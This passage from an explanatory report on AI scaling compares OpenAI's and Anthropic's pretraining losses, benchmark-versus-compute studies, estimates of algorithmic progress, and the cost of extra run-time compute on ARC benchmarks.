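| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
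| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | – | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are not comparable with OpenAI's, because the two companies used different test texts and their models may also split text into tokens differently. If the scales were the same, Claude 1, from March 2023, would predict text far better than OpenAI's newest model of November 2026. Both companies' losses fell by just over a quarter from the first model to the last, but these percentages aren't directly comparable either, because their meaning depends on the irreducible loss of each text.

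Anthropic's losses can be compared with one another, and the break in their trend is less clear than in OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the models released in 2026, it fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. From Mythos Preview to the best internal model, it fell by 0.025, or about 0.043 a year. Some of that faster rate may come from the dates used, since developers finish models some time before releasing them, and an internal model can appear on the chart sooner. METR, in an update that Techkoll describes, also finds the acceleration at Anthropic less distinct, and notes that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, when OpenAI's was relatively flat.

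### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

More compute is one possible explanation for the fall in OpenAI's loss. If OpenAI kept the same methods, its loss would have moved further along the old curve, and the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken about 11 times as much compute, assuming an irreducible loss of 0.5 for OpenAI's code, or about 34 times as much, assuming 0.6. These figures use the exponent from Chinchilla's formula (−0.178 for the reducible loss), which comes from different text and much smaller models, so they only illustrate the scale. OpenAI's compute probably did rise a lot. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest figure in Epoch AI's database.

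Better methods would lower the loss at the same compute, so on a chart of loss against compute, the 2026 models would lie below the line through the earlier ones. Neither company has published such a chart, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Raschka asked for one on the day OpenAI's record came out.

AI systems may have helped researchers find those methods. If so, the pace should keep rising as the systems improve, and developers with similar tools should speed up at about the same time. Capability scores offer some indirect evidence against this. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread still running in late 2026, compares each company's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in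 late 2025. Each company sped up only once, and they did so at different times. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was later to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning is not reflected in the loss, so this argument cannot explain the break in OpenAI's loss.

The most specific explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as combining the results of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and then put chips to work in larger runs, which it had been unable to do before. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and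 the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for another run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline for judging other explanations.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), published months before the break, supports part of this account. It argued that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because extra post-training brought better returns at the time. It also predicted that training compute would grow again once post-training became a large share of the total. Anthropic's steadier curve also fits this account, since a company without a backlog would have no sudden catch-up.

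A backlog can speed up progress only until OpenAI has used it up. Loss should then fall more slowly, and the average rate over the whole record may predict future progress better than the rate since February. From GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, that average is about 0.065 a year, three times the rate before the break and less than half the rate after it. If AI-assisted research is the main cause of the faster decline, the fast rate should continue or increase. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two or three months at the rate since February, six months at the average rate, and about a year and a half at the old rate.

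The public evidence favours the backlog explanation, mainly because it also accounts for the long pause, but does not rule out the others. The backlog consisted of better methods and unused compute, and AI systems could have contributed to the methods.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On the day Anthropic published its loss curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks outsiders overestimate the compute Claude models need and that much of the recent progress came from algorithms. Several US laws on AI also use 10²⁶ as a threshold. A run of that size costs about $190 million at the illustrative rates used earlier.

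*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a reply in which McCandlish clarified that the count includes post-training. The count covers single training runs, so it excludes the experiments before them. McCandlish did not give a figure for each model. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov also notes that the type of arithmetic is unclear, and the same FLOP count takes less chip time in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit.

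Epoch AI also asked in 2025 whether a model's compute total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training text for it. A developer that leaves that compute out can report a modest figure for a model that could not exist without a much larger training run.

Even so, the disclosure led outsiders to revise their estimates. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on hardware equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov halved the hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s and cut the estimated model size from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion.

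The disclosure shows that the frontier can advance without a larger training run than the last. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which hold the training recipe fixed. A developer with a better recipe can reach a lower loss, use a smaller run, or do some of each. In a hypothetical example from Nesov, Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Another model of the same quality would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and a better one would take more.

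Kaplan goes further and argues that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A frontier model is therefore still expensive to develop even if its final run is small. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic cannot see their figures. If he is right, a competitor with the same compute would get a weaker model until it learned the same methods.

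### What loss leaves out

Loss on a base model cannot register anything a model learns in post-training. Kaplan demonstrates this with four OpenAI models, placing their losses from OpenAI's record beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict the next token about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a developer comparing them by loss alone would pick the weaker model. At Anthropic, three successive Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

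OpenAI doesn't dispute this, and explains in its own post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower perplexity. At first, reinforcement learning greatly reduced the need for pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining. Epoch AI called the estimate rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

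Loss can also fall quickly without a matching jump in capability scores. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index has a break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long answer, and the balance between these strengths has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Both raise benchmark scores, because benchmarks let a model write as much as it needs. On this account, capability scores could rise steadily while the main source of progress shifted from longer reasoning to better prediction. The researchers present this as a hypothesis in a research note, which METR reviews less closely than its reports.

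Over longer periods, capability rises as loss falls. From Fable 5 to Anthropic's best internal model, loss fell by 0.025 and the capability score rose by 16.4 points. The relationship is less reliable from one model to the next. The internal model of August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. Comparisons between the two companies are even less reliable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

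Small choices in training can also change the loss without affecting the finished product. One of Kaplan's examples is how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining. A different schedule can worsen a base model's loss without affecting its performance after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, so a developer could deliberately make it worse with almost no harm to its business.

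## Released models compared: benchmark scores against training compute

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in post-training, so some researchers compare released models by their benchmark scores instead. They collect scores for hundreds or thousands of models, estimate the compute used to pretrain each one, and look at how scores vary with compute. These comparisons cover the models people use, including sizes that few laboratories could afford to train as experiments.

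### The best score for a given amount of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,000 open-weight models that already had scores and more than 2,000 that the team tested, released between 2022 and 2026. Most of the existing scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Many of the models are variants that outsiders post-trained from the same base model. These variants have the same pretraining compute, but their scores differ widely.

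The team wanted to know what score a developer with a fixed pretraining budget could expect after competent post-training. An average would be misleading because many variants are poor. The top score would be misleading too, because it rises as more people try, and a single suspicious model can set it. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks where the next best variant scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that 98% of models at each compute level should fall below. Their fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it. The curve has the form:

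score = floor + height ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

C is the pretraining compute, the floor is the lowest score the curve allows, and the height is how far the curve can rise above the floor. The constant b sets how steep the rise is, and a sets where it happens. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A more flexible curve did not predict the scores of later models any better.

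At 10²⁴ FLOP, a run that costs about $2 million at the illustrative rates used earlier, the curves give these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
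| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

A developer can plan with such figures only if they stay valid as methods improve. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, ending in March 2025, and tested each period's curve on the next period's models. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many new models scored above the old curve, as they did on IFEval in the earliest test. The test is fairly loose, because a flat line that ignored compute missed the 98% target by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 points for the curves.

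The models the team tested itself are stronger evidence, because some of them came out as late as March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The curves fitted to the leaderboard still lay above nearly all of them, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Post-training can apparently teach a small model to solve competition problems, but a small model can store fewer facts.

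Zhang and colleagues also compared the post-trained models with their developers' original base models. The base models were close to the curve for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the score attainable after post-training rose consistently with compute. Compute therefore predicts the score a model can reach after post-training better than it predicts the base model's score. One likely reason is that a base model may be able to solve a problem but not answer in the form the test requires. The comparison also favours the post-trained models, because taking the best of many variants gives a smoother trend than single scores do, and the fitted curve cannot slope downwards.

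### Why a smooth fall in loss gives an S-curve

As in the "chocolate" example, loss can fall smoothly while an answer changes from wrong to right all at once. As training improves the probabilities, the model gets the easiest questions right first and the hardest last. If most of a benchmark's questions are moderately difficult, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Questions that need several correct steps have a similar effect. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a model initially gets each step wrong 45% of the time, and every tenfold increase in compute removes a third of those errors, as it does for the reducible loss in Chinchilla's formula. Over seven such increases, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.3% to 3%, 11%, 24%, 39%, 54%, 67% and 77%. The error per step falls by a third each time, but the gain in score grows from 2.5 points to more than 15 and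 then shrinks to 10.

Loss and accuracy can also move in opposite directions, because loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for a model that chooses between two answers with the same confidence every time:

loss = −accuracy × ln(confidence) − (1 − accuracy) × ln(1 − confidence)

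By this formula, a model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but 99% confident has a higher loss, 0.70, because the formula heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. An S-curve based on loss is therefore reliable only for models whose confidence relates to their accuracy in a similar way.

### Is there a wall?

An S-curve fitted to benchmark scores flattens near the top of the scale even if the models keep improving. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) interprets this flattening as a limit on language models. In Shukla's S-curve fit to MMLU-Pro scores, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute shrinks from about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla summarizes this as one to two points per tenfold increase and concludes that scale alone will not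 lead to human-level AI.

The data do not support that conclusion, because Shukla assumed the S-shape, on which gains shrink to almost nothing near the top. Shukla fixed the curve's position with two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and obtained a ceiling near 95%. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Chinchilla's formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the reducible loss falls only about half as fast with compute as with model size.

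The effect of the ceiling disappears if one measures scores by their odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro scores corrected for lucky guesses and took account of each model's developer and release date. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the natural logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. The same improvement looks very different depending on the starting score:

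| Score before | Score after ten times the compute | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 16 points | 19% |
| 50% | 69% | 19 points | 38% |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 52% |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points | 53% |

For a model that scores 95%, a gain of less than three points can remove more than half of the remaining mistakes, which matters a lot to someone who has to check the answers.

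Frontier models reached this part of the curve some time ago. GPT-4.5, the best model in the data of Mertens and colleagues, scored 84.6% in early 2025 after correction for guessing, or about 86% before it. Shukla's curve reaches 90% by 10²⁵ FLOP, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 400 times that much compute. Unlike GPT-4.5, many later models reason at length before they answer, and a curve based on training compute alone cannot capture this difference.

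MMLU-Pro can therefore say little about progress since 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem by combining benchmarks of very different difficulty, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain. They model every score with the same formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The team fitted C, D and α jointly to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Once every new model passes an easy benchmark, only harder ones affect the comparison, so capability has no fixed maximum.

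The index shows no sign of a plateau. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra first in September with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Part of the rise comes from better methods and longer reasoning, so it does not by itself refute the claim that scaling alone no longer improves models.

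To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because models in a family share a training recipe. Capability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units on the paper's original capability scale, about 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Capability scores also track the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. When the two fits are combined, ten times the compute corresponds to tasks about four times as long.

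There are still signs that each tenfold increase in compute improves scores less at larger scale. Llama 3.1, the newest and largest of the three families, gained 0.28 units per tenfold increase, compared with 0.41 and 0.46 for the older two. Among major developers, Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase multiplied the odds by 3.0 in the smaller half of the models and by 1.6 in the larger half. Errors in the compute estimates could explain some of this, since random errors flatten a fitted slope and outsiders know least about the largest models.

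### Guessed compute and leaked questions

Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Developers of large closed models publish neither number, so for 16 models the team used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. From these they calculated about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model is less than a quarter of that, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which was released a year and a half later. The error affects one of the paper's main results, that frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took no more compute than GPT-6 Astra, the growth was under 1,200-fold.

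The team concluded that 80–90% of the performance of frontier models comes from their compute, and this held when it left out all 16 models. Across the whole sample, though, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score, and nearly half of the differences were unrelated to compute, release date or developer. Among models from the same developer and period, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. A compute budget is therefore a much better guide to the best score a developer could reach than to the score of any particular model.

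Test questions can also leak into training data. A model trained on the answers scores higher without being more capable, and the questions have had more time to leak into the training data of later models. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by checking whether models released after AIME 2025, a mathematics exam held in February 2025, scored higher on it than their results on an older mathematics test would predict. Among 90 models, the later ones scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). The check covers only one exam and cannot rule out modest leakage.

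On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, extra compute brought little or no gain on five of the six benchmarks by the third of four periods. Zhang and colleagues think those benchmarks were too old or had leaked into training data. A curve fitted to the scores would have suggested that scaling had ended.

### How fast the compute for a fixed score falls

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. This is difficult to measure because methods improve over the same period that training compute grows. If a 2025 model beats a 2023 model that used a tenth of the compute, the scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more compute.

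Ho and colleagues use the slopes from the Llama families to work out how much capability the growth in compute should have added to frontier models, and attribute the rest to better methods. On average, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of six a year. The result depends heavily on the slope. The factor is 4 with Llama 2's slope but 20 with Llama 3.1's, which attributes less of the improvement to compute and therefore more to methods. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

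Mertens and colleagues instead compare models trained with the same compute in different periods. In their data, reaching a given MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first, a decrease of about 3.5 times per year.

The newest estimate of how fast the compute needed falls, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), combines four earlier ones. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a factor of 3.2 a year, which other researchers inferred from the falling prices of open-weight models. The other three estimates get a sixth each: 2.7 a year from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 (a halving every 8.4 months), 2.5 from image recognition, and about 1.1 from improvements that work equally well at any scale. The combined rate is 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The weights are a judgement, and Tadepalli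 notes that estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher figure. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level on a capability index, and finds that this minimum halves every two months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and finds a factor of only 1.6 a year.

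| Source | What the estimate holds fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training data and model size | 1.6 times | – |
| Tadepalli | Performance, four estimates combined | 2.5 times | 1.5–7.5 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | 3.5 times | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability on many benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Capability level, cheapest model to reach it | 60 times | – |

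Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. MIRI's measures how quickly a developer can catch up with a result that others have already achieved. The models that reach a given level with the least compute are often distilled from larger ones, and the estimate leaves out the larger models' training compute. For example, Mertens and colleagues report that, among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, so their figure is a better guide to progress at the frontier.

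Gundlach's low figure leaves out improvements in data, which may account for most of the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" is probably the wrong name for this reason. A factor of three to six a year is a reasonable working figure for a developer that builds its own frontier models, but none of these studies rules out half or twice that rate.

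### Does algorithmic progress itself need compute?

Some algorithmic improvements may help only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing well-known improvements from small models one at a time. Most saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements, including the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the design language models commonly used before the transformer. An earlier study of published models estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

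The gap narrows at larger scale because the transformer's advantage grows. In the experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extend both trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate a 352-fold advantage. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's contributes a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work at any scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400-fold, of which a laboratory with small computers would have seen a small fraction.

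The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The rate also depends on the baseline. As compute grows, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs increases by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A fast historical rate therefore does not guarantee further gains over the models in use today.

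If this account is right, a chip shortage would slow the discovery of better methods as well as the training of larger models, because a method that helps only at large scale looks unpromising in a small test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may instead have found methods suited to large runs because they were preparing for large runs. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

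In a 2025 study, Whitfill and Wu tested whether more staff can make up for less compute and, according to Tadepalli, got opposite results from two ways of counting compute. When they counted all the compute that laboratories use for research, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, where anything above 1 means that one can easily replace the other. When they counted only experiments close to the size of a frontier model, the elasticity was about zero, so extra staff could not make up for missing compute.

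The history of scaling laws supports the second result in at least one important case. Kaplan's team drew its advice on model size from small experiments, and developers followed it until DeepMind ran larger ones. Anthropic's report that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is evidence that better methods can replace larger final runs. The count leaves out experiments, so it is not evidence that better methods can replace large experiments.

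## Experiments that spend more computation on each answer

A released model's score also depends on how much computation it uses on each question. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. It can make many separate attempts, if there is some way to choose among them. Or it can work as an agent, taking actions such as running code, reading the results and trying again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. All three methods use more tokens, so for a given model the token count is a reasonable measure of run-time compute.

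In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model given extra run-time compute could outperform one 14 times its size on maths problems, provided the small model could already solve some problems of that kind. Developers have since added effort settings to their products, which let users choose how long the model reasons.

### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten, and its attempts are independent of one another. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and n is the number of attempts, then:

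chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. It rises to 90% with 22 attempts and 99% with 44. If a checker can recognise a right answer, the model can stop as soon as it finds one, so a limit of 44 attempts uses only about ten on average.

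Without a checker, most of this gain disappears. A user who picks at random from 44 answers is still right only one time in ten. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be the most common. An imperfect checker also limits accuracy. If the model is right 10% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, the first accepted answer is right only 69% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

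The formula also assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem. A model that averages 10% on a benchmark may solve the same tenth of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts don't raise its score.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from a checker that tells it whether its answers are right. They did the study at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model worked on each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer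 had been saved. A run also ended when the model used up its token budget or submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The checker made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. With a checker, later submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points over the first submission, compared with 9.3 points without one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, the gains were 16.0 points with a checker and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the checker made no statistically significant difference. Models can often test their own code, so an outside check gives them less new information.

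Even the gains without a checker are larger than a real user would see, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as correct if any of its submissions was right, and a user would not know which one to trust. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

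The same data can be used to compare one long run with ten short ones that use the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 41.7% of the questions, while at least one of ten short runs solved 60.6%. On HealthBench, splitting the tokens this way raised the share of conversations with a good answer from 50.1% to 78.4%. But these gains again depend on someone being able to identify the best of the ten answers, which a patient asking for medical advice usually can't do. On the two programming benchmarks and on FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, splitting the tokens added only 3 to 6 points. Short runs on such tasks often end before the model has made much progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs overtook one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens.

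Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the test had only twelve problems.

### Longer reasoning

OpenAI published a straight-line chart of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics exam against run-time compute. It removed the numbers from the compute axis, which evidently spanned a factor of about 100. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reads the chart as a rise from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost the same pattern on another version of the exam. Ord finds the same climb on many reasoning benchmarks, though some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

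Reasoning models also went through more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, so a higher score could come from better training as well as from longer answers. To separate the two, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming Anthropic had built the newer model from the older. Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it at the same answer length. That gap is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

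On the MATH Level 5 problems, training added 6 points and longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens, added 28. The gains were 9 and 15 points on the GPQA Diamond science questions, and 4 and 45 on a mock version of AIME. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training. They had compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off, but Sonnet 3.7 still wrote answers about twice as long, so some of the apparent gain from training came from longer answers.

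Ord's split covers one pair of models, and the two parts are not really independent, because reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to use such long reasoning. A buyer can still use the split to estimate what the improvement costs, since an answer with 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much.

### What the highest settings cost

The best-known test of using far more compute per answer took place in December 2024. The ARC Prize foundation publishes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview version of OpenAI's o3 did on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560 a puzzle. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both cases, so the whole gain came from making more attempts.

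Spending 172 times as much compute roughly halved the error. The score rose about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, far less than the 30 points on o1's chart, partly because the preview started much nearer the top of the scale. The dollar figures are estimates based on the price of a later product, o3-pro. At either compute level, the model cost more per puzzle than a person, whom ARC Prize could pay about $5.

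Later models do better for much less money, and their effort settings show how quickly the gains shrink. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, on the original puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and a harder set (ARC-AGI-2):

| Effort setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
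| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | – | – |

On ARC-AGI-1, raising effort from low to medium costs about a third more and removes over a quarter of the errors. Raising it from high to max more than doubles the cost and adds half a point to the score. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8's runs at max effort timed out before finishing the set.

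More effort does not always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) covers a newer benchmark made of turn-based games without instructions, in which the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the model and the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and the bill for the whole benchmark:

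| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Total cost | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, the highest effort setting gave the best score at the lowest cost. This is probably because a model that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves, and each additional move requires processing the game again. Keeping the model's reasoning raised the score far more than any effort setting did, and cost less. Run-time compute can therefore be wasted, and the score at a given cost depends partly on the software around the model.

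Testing such models is also expensive. Running GPT-6 Astra at all six settings in both harnesses cost about $359,000, and the newest models have almost no room left to improve on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026.

### Long agent runs

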